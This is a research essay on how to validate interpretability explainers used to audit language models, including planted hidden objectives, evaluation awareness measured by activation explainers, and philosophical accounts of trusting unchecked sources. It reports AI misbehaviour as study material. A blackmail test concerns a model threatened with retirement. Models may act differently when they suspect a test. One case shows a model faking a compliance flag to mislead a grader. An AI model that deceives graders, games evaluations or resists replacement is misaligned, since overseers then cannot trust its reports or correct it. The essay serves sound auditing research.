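An NLA starts as a copy of its subject model, so this one's weights already contained some knowledge of the invented Oxford study. Its explanations sometimes named the study, but the NLA could have been drawing on that knowledge instead of reading the study from the activation. An NLA trained on a later layer is evidence against this, because it mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general, even though it would have started with the same knowledge. A more direct test would be to give the NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned the study.

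This distinction matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, because information stored in the copied weights came from the model too. It matters a great deal if someone claims that the model's activations represented reward models at a particular point in its answer.

The success rate may also not apply to natural objectives. The audit agent's instructions were to look for the cause of the model's misalignment, which implied that there was something to find. The planted objective also came from documents that described it. An objective that arose gradually from rewards might never have been described, which could make it harder for an NLA to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern, that a model might be unable to express a hidden trigger even though other methods could detect it.

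### Comparing explanations with published findings

Testing an explainer on circuits that human experts have already studied would take less work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six circuit-analysis tasks from earlier papers. In one of them, the subject model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

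An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 examined each component separately. It could see which tokens an attention head drew on, apply the logit lens, and replace activations with those from another prompt. It made 6,382 such tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. It then grouped components that seemed to have the same function, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions with those in the original papers.

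The agent's results agreed fairly well with the experts', but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step. Haklay and colleagues then investigated why, and found that agreement with the experts was a poor measure of either system's ability to analyse a circuit.

Claude could already recall at least one of the answers. When the team asked it about the circuit for the Mary and John task without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components by layer and number and described their functions. Its recall was easy to miss because it didn't mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. On another task, it guessed much of the mechanism from the nature of the problem. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the Mary and John circuit.

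Claude was using the experimental results, not only recalling the paper. The team mixed the results with scrambled versions of themselves, gradually increasing the scrambled share. Performance hardly changed at first but fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, which should not have happened if Claude had only been reciting the paper. The stable scores at lower levels of scrambling are harder to interpret, since Claude may have been filling gaps from memory or may have found the pattern despite the noise.

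The experts' accounts were not always a reliable standard either. One paper had described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this and rejected the published description would lose marks.

Agreement with a famous paper is not an independent check, because an explainer that cannot analyse circuits could still recite the paper's answer. The comparison is more useful if the paper appeared after the explainer's training data ended. Khan and colleagues chose their addition circuit partly for this reason, and left two versions of the Mary and John task out of their benchmark.

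#### Exchanging components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither experts nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. They exchanged the weights that determine where each head looks (KQ) separately from those that determine what it copies (OV). After each exchange, they measured how far the model's predictions for the next token had moved from the original ones. The distance between two heads is the average of the two changes:

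$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. To score a grouping, take a head's average distance $a$ from the others in its group and its average distance $b$ from the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

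The score is positive if the head is closer to its own group and negative if it is closer to another. For example, a head at a distance of 0.20 from its own group and 0.25 from another has a score of 0.2. The results below are averages over all the heads in a circuit.

| Circuit | Random groups | Groups in the original paper | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
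| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking entities | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent did better than chance on every circuit but usually worse than the experts. On the coloured objects circuit, the experts' groupings scored barely above zero, so the agent's low score there may be due as much to the circuit as to the agent. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more closely with the published ones.

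Because the test uses the subject model's own predictions, neither memory nor a persuasive explanation can raise the score of a bad grouping. An agent could still get a good score by remembering a good grouping. The test also ignores what the agent calls each group, so describing every head as a "punctuation head" would not change the score of a correct grouping. The test can refute a claim that two heads do the same job, but a team needs another check to find out what the job is.

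The number of runs needed rises quickly with the size of the circuit. A circuit with 18 heads has 153 pairs, so two exchanges per pair on each of 40 examples take about 12,000 runs of the subject model. A circuit with 64 heads takes about 161,000.

### Tracing a chain of checks backwards

Researchers sometimes judge one tool by a standard that another tool provides. Tracing each result behind the reported score back to its source helps show whether such a check is independent.

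Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe features of a subject model, Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained in this way scored 76.2 out of 100 on features it had not seen before. Traced backwards, the score has five links:

1. GPT-4.1-mini awarded the score by comparing the explainer's description with a reference label.
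2. The reference label came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features.
3. A language model had written that label after reading texts on which the feature was active.
4. A sparse autoencoder had picked out the feature.
5. The autoencoder had learned from the recorded activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

The explainer also learned from Neuronpedia labels how to write descriptions. If the model that wrote those labels regularly confused exaggeration with sarcasm, the explainer would learn the same mistake. GPT-4.1-mini would then reward it for agreeing with the reference, so the score could not reveal the error.

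Li and colleagues show that the reference labels contain many mistakes. They examined 100 descriptions that scored zero and attributed 43.5% of these failures to poor reference labels, 11% to the judge, and 18% to features that are active too rarely to describe well. Only about 27% were clearly the explainer's errors. In one case of a poor reference label, the feature is active on phrases such as "rather than". The label mentions technical and computational terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

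This analysis makes the explainer look better than its score suggests, but the sample contains only disagreements. If the explainer and the reference label make the same mistake, the explainer gets a high score and the case never enters the sample. To find shared mistakes, someone would have to compare high-scoring descriptions with the texts on which the features are active.

The team's second score comes from simulation, so it is closer to the measurements. The explainer scored 45.1, slightly better than the reference labels it had learned from, which scored 43.3. But the judge model had also learned from Neuronpedia labels, so it might interpret words in the same unusual way as the explainer.

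#### Predictions that the subject model can refute

Li and colleagues also trained explainers on two tasks that don't use reference labels. In the first, researchers replace an activation in the subject model with one from a different prompt, and the explainer predicts whether the model's answer changes, and to what. For example, the two prompts might ask for the capitals of different countries. In the second, the subject model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, and the explainer predicts what it would answer without the hint. The researchers find the correct predictions for both tasks by running the subject model.

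The figures below are the percentages of predictions that were exactly right.

| Subject model | Task | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced activation | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replaced activation | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed hint | 63.8 | 56.7 |

In every row, the trained copy predicted the subject model's behaviour better than the other model did. This holds in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being the better explainer. Without training, Qwen3-8B got only 5.0% and 8.9% of the predictions about itself exactly right.

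These tests can expose a bad explainer even if both the explainer and its judge rate the explanation as correct, because the outcome comes from the subject model. They only work for explanations that make definite predictions, and each prediction requires an experiment. An explainer that correctly predicts the effect of a hint could still be wrong about other parts of the same model.

### Accuracy and independence

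The same study suggests that an explainer's similarity to the subject model matters more than its general ability. The next table compares five trained explainers of Llama-3.1-8B, with simulation scores in the last two columns. The explainers had trained only on single features, so whole activations were a new kind of input.

| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to the subject's | Agreement with reference labels | Predicted activity, new features | Predicted activity, whole activations |
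|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is more capable than the subject. It did as well as the subject's own copy at predicting activity on new features, but far worse on whole activations. Llama-3-8B, a slightly older relative of the subject, did as well as the copy. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations and does not require being the same model.

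The larger model may do worse partly because it needs an extra layer to convert the subject's activations, which differ in size from its own. When that layer started from random values, the score on whole activations was 12.6. Training the layer beforehand to match the two models' activations raised the score to 33.8, and a better conversion might raise it further.

An explainer closely related to the subject model is likely to write more accurate descriptions, but it is also more likely to share the subject's blind spots. If the subject represents sarcasm and exaggeration in nearly the same way, a copy of it may be unable to tell them apart, and another copy used as the judge would then miss the error. A model from a different family might make more mistakes overall and still be the better judge, provided its mistakes differ from the explainer's.

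The conflict is less serious if one model doesn't have to do both jobs. A team can use a close relative of the audited model to write the explanations, since accuracy is what matters at that stage, and then test them with a method that would expose the relative's likely errors. Li and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model's descriptions of itself as a fast source of information that people must confirm with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The NLA audit also separated the two jobs. A copy of the audited model produced the explanations, and the developers' knowledge of its training provided the correct answer.

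### Comparing the options

Two cheaper checks are available to almost any team.

**Human spot checks.** People can compare a random sample of labels with texts that activate the features and texts that don't. This can expose a misreading shared by every model involved. The result depends on how carefully people read and how many labels they check. Even if all 50 labels in a sample are correct, the error rate among all the labels could still be almost 6%.

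**Explainers from other model families.** A second explainer can label the same features with little extra work, and the team can look for mistakes where the two clearly disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text and may misread a feature in the same way.

| Check | What it can refute | Main cost | What it still takes on trust |
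|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A claim about what a state does | Human work on each prompt, sometimes a substitute model | That researchers changed the right state and no backup hid the effect |
| Planted circuit | A claim that the explainer is reliable on simple circuits | Building models and writing the correct descriptions | That natural circuits are similar enough |
| Planted objective | A claim that an auditing tool can find a known objective | Training a special model and running many audits | The grader, and that natural objectives leave similar traces |
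| Published explanations | A claim that the explainer can reproduce expert findings | Low, but few circuits are available | That the experts are right and the explainer hasn't memorised their work |
| Exchanging components | A claim that two attention heads do the same job | Thousands of runs per circuit | The description of the job |
| Predicting an experiment | A claim that the explainer can forecast the subject's behaviour | One experiment per prediction | That success extends to claims nobody has tested |
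| Human spot check | A label that doesn't fit the texts | Several minutes of reading per label | The readers' judgment and the sample |
| Second explainer | A claim that the label is the obvious reading | Low | That the two models don't share the error |

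## Deciding what to believe when no independent check exists

None of these checks can settle some claims about a model. A leading example is the claim that a model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Developers need to know whether this happens, because a safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after reading that he is going to retire the model and is having an affair. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suggestion that the situation might be a test. But an NLA explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that describes the model correctly, its restraint is weaker evidence of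 how it would act in a real situation.

### What Anthropic measured

The team picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. A grader model then decided whether each explanation referred to a test or benchmark, and one such explanation was enough to count the whole transcript as "aware". A separate grader looked for signs of awareness in what the model wrote.

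Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader reads explanations much as people do, but not that the explanations are true. It also doesn't give the error rate for whole transcripts. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations, independently of one another, the share of ordinary transcripts counted as aware would be

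$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

The measured share was far lower, with only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code counted as aware. The team treated this 4% as an approximate noise level and compared it with 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The share of aware transcripts was above 5% on 10 of them, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote anything suggesting it suspected a test. With so few Claude Code transcripts, the 95% interval for the noise level runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

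The team also steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt with a statement that it was in a test, and subtracted its activations on a matched prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference to the model's activations raised the NLA measure, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

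### A state that tracks tests or a belief about them

These results are good evidence that some state of the model differs between tests and ordinary use, and that the NLA detects it. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but object that the results don't show that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The likelihood ratio between the two interpretations is therefore close to 1, and more comparisons of the same kind would not raise it.

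Details of the measurement support their objection. Some of the explanations that counted as aware mention only a format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a set of programming problems). A model can recognise a test format without believing that it is being tested. The two Claude Code transcripts that counted as aware were both conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure also counts transcripts in which testing is just the topic.

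Steering is the best evidence that the model believes it is being tested, since the team built the steering direction from a statement about being tested, not from a benchmark's format. But the direction may represent only the topic of testing, in which case the NLA detected what the researchers had just added. In three alignment evaluations, subtracting the direction also made the model less likely to write that it was in a test. This result is more informative because the state seems to influence what the model writes. However, it doesn't cover the disputed cases, because in those the model doesn't write about tests.

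Other situations could separate the readings better. The table shows what each reading predicts for the NLA measure.

| Situation | Belief about being tested | Recognition of a test format | Topic of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real user pastes in an exam question | Low | High | Low |
| A real user asks for help designing an evaluation | Low | Low | High |
| A realistic test contains one clue that the user is invented | High | Low | Low |

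Even the pattern in the first column would leave some doubt, because the state might represent only that the user is fictional. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the model's belief is unobservable and their measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

An auditor may still have to decide how much to believe such explanations before anyone runs a better experiment. Philosophers have asked a similar question about sources of belief in general. The auditor can try three of their answers, along with a fourth that Šekrst and Geld propose for NLAs.

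### Demanding proof of reliability first

The strictest answer is to believe nothing from a source until someone has shown that it is reliable. Applied to every source, this leads to what philosophers call the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the ancient sceptics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as a conflict between two plausible claims:

1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
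2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

By claim 1, we can use a second source to check the first only if we already know that the second is reliable. By claim 2, that requires some of its beliefs to be known truths, which takes a third source. We have only a finite number of sources, so we eventually have to rely on one whose reliability we were trying to establish. Since each piece of knowledge has to come before the other, we can have neither. The demand meant to prevent epistemic circularity therefore leads to a circle in which nobody can know anything.

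Demanding prior proof only from explainer models doesn't have this result, because people can rely on their eyes and instruments in the meantime. But a small version of the problem returns for unspoken beliefs. To check whether an NLA describes them correctly, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes. To identify those cases, they need a reliable way to detect unspoken beliefs, which is what they wanted the NLA for.

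Researchers can partly make up for the lack of an independent check by training a model to have a known hidden objective, which gives them an answer to compare explanations with. Šekrst and Geld point out that a production model has no such known answer. They conclude that the usual advice, to treat explanations as hypotheses and verify them by other means, works where it is least needed and fails for hidden objectives and deception.

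It is sensible to require proof before an audit presents an explanation as established, but barring auditors from reading unproven explanations would discard useful leads. When Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, explanations that nobody had verified led the team to the faulty training data. An auditor who ignores explanations must still decide how far to trust a test that the model may have recognised as a test.

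### Trusting by default

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, held that people know their faculties are reliable without inferring it from anything else, through a special faculty, common sense. But the only way to know that common sense is reliable seems to be through common sense itself. This looks like an even easier way to establish reliability than bootstrapping. If we can't find out that a guru is reliable by compiling his pronouncements, we surely can't do it by taking his word that he is. Reid himself thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

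Crispin Wright took a more cautious view in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)* (2004). He argued that people have an "entitlement" to take certain things for granted, a kind of warrant that requires no evidence. He drew on Wittgenstein, who compared some propositions to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. Wright counted the reliability of perception among these propositions, because nobody can collect evidence about the world without assuming it, and refusing to assume it would bring "cognitive paralysis". In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), he allowed that this kind of warrant might take several forms.

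The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Pritchard (2005) with the objection that Wright shows only that trusting our senses is practical. We may have to trust them, but that is not a reason to think they are accurate. Alston's later defence of perception has the same weakness. He argued that people can't suspend all belief and have no better-supported practices to switch to, but a sceptic can accept both claims and still doubt that perception is accurate.

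Two further objections concern what an entitlement can support. Wright himself raised the "leaching" problem, that well-justified beliefs can hardly rest on something less secure than they are. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that this remains a serious difficulty. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the opposite worry, that a person could too easily turn a mere entitlement to accept something into a justification for believing it. For example, a team might assume that an NLA detects beliefs, collect 200 explanations that mention beliefs, and then present them as evidence that it does.

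Wright's view doesn't cover an NLA, whether or not it holds for perception, because a person who declines to trust an NLA can still investigate nearly everything else, including most questions about the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention other ways to look for unspoken awareness, such as asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation.

They give two reasons for preferring the NLA to a follow-up question. Such a question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. The verbalizer sees only one activation, and since its training rewards a full description, it may be honest where the model would not be. Šekrst and Geld reply that a full description can identify a state completely without saying what the state does. They compare this with human testimony. We believe someone who says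 that coriander tastes like soap to her, because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. If she adds that this is why she left the restaurant early, she is making a claim about causes, which people often get wrong while sounding just as sure. Nobody has established that a verbalizer is reliable about what a state is or what it causes.

### When there is already a reason to doubt

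Defenders of default trust also accept that it has a limit. Bergmann thinks that circular support can't restore trust in a source once a person has reason to doubt it. Such a reason is called a defeater, and it removes the justification for beliefs based on the source. Bergmann calls epistemic circularity malignant when there is a defeater and benign otherwise.

According to *Epistemic circularity squared* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs can't answer doubts about one's own faculties but adds that people don't have such doubts. That defence is plausible for eyesight, but it doesn't work for NLAs once someone knows that comparing their explanations with the text has revealed false claims. These errors are a defeater for trust in NLA explanations. Another explanation from the same NLA can't remove it, and neither can a high reconstruction score, since the NLAs that produced the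 false claims also reconstructed activations well.

If a verbalizer makes false claims about a text, we should also doubt its claims about beliefs, because it produces both kinds of claim in the same paragraph. That doubt should remain unless there is positive evidence that the verbalizer is more accurate about beliefs than about texts.

Evidence from outside the NLA can weaken the doubt. Recurring claims were more often true when checked against the text, which gives an auditor some reason to prefer them. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not show that this holds for claims about beliefs, and a verbalizer that describes benchmark questions as "tests" by default would repeat that description at every token.

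The defeater doesn't undermine the comparison between evaluations and ordinary use, because the comparison doesn't assume that any explanation is true. It uses the explanations like instrument readings, to test whether they change with the conditions. They can change even if what they say is misleading.

### Appealing to agreement among results

Another answer is that many results that fit together can support one another. Ernest Sosa offers a version of this idea in *Reflective Knowledge in the Best Circles* (1997). He distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of how one's sources work and why they are reliable. According to *Reflective Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone who has animal knowledge of a fact lacks reflective knowledge of it if her best answer to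 whether she knows it is "Maybe I do and maybe I don't."

Reflective knowledge satisfies Cohen's principle, but Van Cleve objects that, like coherentism, it makes knowledge no harder to get. A person can start with animal knowledge from a source, use the source's track record to infer that it is reliable, and add this conclusion to her other beliefs. Her beliefs are then coherent enough for her animal knowledge to become reflective, though she reasoned exactly as Roxanne did. *Reflective Knowledge and Epistemic Circularity* (2011) argues that, on one interpretation, Sosa can't fully solve the problem of easy knowledge without proving that this kind of circle is harmless.

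Coherence has a different weakness in the case of evaluation awareness, where it can't favour either of two accounts because both predict the same results. The NLA measure is low in ordinary use and higher on evaluations, rises and falls with steering, and tends to fall when prompts become more realistic. These results fit equally well with the claim that Opus 4.6 believes it is in a test and the claim that it recognises artificial prompts.

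People who hold a coherent account can also explain away a result that doesn't fit it. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA measure detected awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss the few in which the model mentions a test. This is reasonable, but they also found that explanations of tokens next to those passages did not express awareness. The model's own words are an unusually direct comparison, and the NLA did poorly against them. Someone already convinced that the NLA detects beliefs could say that, at those tokens, the belief is stored elsewhere. That may be true, but the agreement among the other results doesn't support it.

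Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. The team reports strong agreement between NLA explanations and sparse autoencoder features, though the features often stood for broader concepts. The autoencoders learned without the verbalizer, so this agreement supports the general themes of the explanations. But a feature for "testing" would be consistent with the model believing it is being tested, with text formatted like a test, or with testing as the topic.

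### Carrying over an error rate

Šekrst and Geld propose a more practical answer, which is to measure how often an NLA's checkable claims are false and use that rate as a lower bound on the probability that an uncheckable claim is false. If 30% of an NLA's claims about texts were false, researchers could give one of its claims about beliefs at most a 70% chance of being true before further evidence. Šekrst and Geld caution that the two kinds of claim may not have the same error rate.

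The bound would hold if the NLA could be right about a state's role only when it had also identified the state's content. Suppose it identifies the content correctly 80% of the time and describes the role correctly in three-quarters of those cases. It is then right about the role 60% of the time, so its error rate is 40% for role, compared with 20% for content.

The NLA's training also gives some reason to expect more errors about internal states, because Claude could see the texts it summarised but had to imagine what a model might be processing.

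However, the two kinds of claim may differ in how specific they are. NLAs are right more often about general themes than about details, and "the model suspects a test" is more like a theme than a quotation. With invented numbers, suppose that the error rate depends only on how specific a claim is:

| Kind of claim | Error rate | Share of checkable claims | Share of claims about internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
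| General theme | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Specific detail | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | – | 50% | 25% |

The measured rate of 50% is then twice the true rate for internal states, so it is not a lower bound. Comparing themes only with themes would remove this error. Without that adjustment, the 92.6% rate that Lek and colleagues measured for one NLA would be reason to disbelieve almost any claim about a belief, although their figure includes claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts.

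The team measured the rate of false claims on pretraining-like text, which made up about 95% of the NLA's training data, but the awareness results come from conversations and coding sessions. The error rate could be higher there because the material is less familiar to the NLA, but nobody can work out the difference from the existing figure.

The error rate among the claims an auditor picks out can also be far higher than the overall error rate. Suppose she has explanations for 10,000 tokens and searches them for mentions of deception. The model represents deception at 10 tokens, and the NLA mentions it at 8 of them. The NLA also wrongly mentions deception at one in every thousand of the other tokens, or about 10. So about 10 of the 18 mentions she finds are false, even though the NLA rarely makes this mistake.

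And if an explainer deliberately misreported certain subjects, its accuracy on everything else would tell us nothing about them.

The measured rate can therefore serve as a default, though not as a true lower bound. For uncheckable claims, a team should start from the error rate for checkable claims of the same generality on similar text, and should assume a lower rate only if it has evidence for one. It should assume a higher rate for rare or alarming claims that someone found by searching.

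### When to use an unchecked explanation

Independence is the first of three conditions that Šekrst and Geld set for treating an explanation as evidence. The check must be able to refute the explanation, and the verbalizer must not have been able to adapt to the check during training. In practice, a team would test a sample of claims by intervention and give an explanation more credence the more of its predictions came true.

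Their second condition, reference, requires an explanation to be about a state as well as caused by it. Smoke is caused by fire but, unlike the sentence "there is a fire", it can't be false. A high reconstruction score shows that an activation helped cause the text, which is enough to support the words that identify the activation but not a claim about its purpose. They recommend reporting the identifying words and the claim about purpose in separate fields, so readers can see which one the score supports.

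The third condition is the stakes. The more serious the consequences of being wrong, the stronger the evidence must be. An error rate and separate fields may be enough for exploration, but in an audit, the claim about a state's role should pass an intervention test before it enters the record.

For that test, they suggest editing the claim about the role, measuring how the reconstruction changes, and steering the model with the difference. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the team can see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't establish a belief. Their objection to the reward experiment applies here too, since the model may just be responding as it would to a new instruction.

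An auditor seldom needs to know whether a model's internal state is a belief. If a state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use makes the model behave better in tests, the test results are misleading, even if the state responds only to formatting. Auditors can look for this effect by weakening the state and observing what the model does. This partly provides the verification that Šekrst and Geld think is missing in the hardest cases, as long as the auditors claim only that the state affects behaviour.

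How high the standard should be depends on what happens if the claim is true and if it is false. Let $B$ be the net benefit of acting on a true claim and $C$ the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability $p$ that the claim is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If following up an explanation wastes one day when it is wrong and saves 19 days when it is right, it is worth following up when it has more than a 5% chance of being right. If acting on a false claim would do 99 times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, the claim has to be more than 99% likely to be true before acting on it is worthwhile. An auditor can't reach 99% with evidence that fits a rival reading equally well, unless the rival was very unlikely from the start.

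| Use of the explanation | What it needs first | What the team may write |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to look next | An error rate for comparable claims, and preferably the same theme at several tokens | A question to investigate |
| Reporting a comparison in an audit | The same measurement on ordinary transcripts, with the number of transcripts | That explanations mention tests more often in one condition |
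| Reporting what a state does | An intervention whose result appears in the subject model's output | That changing the state changed the behaviour |
| Clearing a model for release | Other evidence that would be sufficient without the explanation | Nothing that rests on the explanation alone |

A case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows how a report can separate facts from hypotheses. The model was supposed to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The audit can state as fact that the model used a macro and that the variable was false, because the transcript shows both. It should present the intention to mislead a grader as a hypothesis and note any test the team has run on it. The false statement is serious enough to justify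 an investigation whatever the model intended.

The absence of a worrying explanation needs just as much care. The blackmail test shows that the NLA measure can miss awareness that the model put into words. Reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because the NLA writes around 500 tokens for each activation. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in 50 explanations should therefore report how many tokens she sampled and not conclude that the model believed the situation was real.
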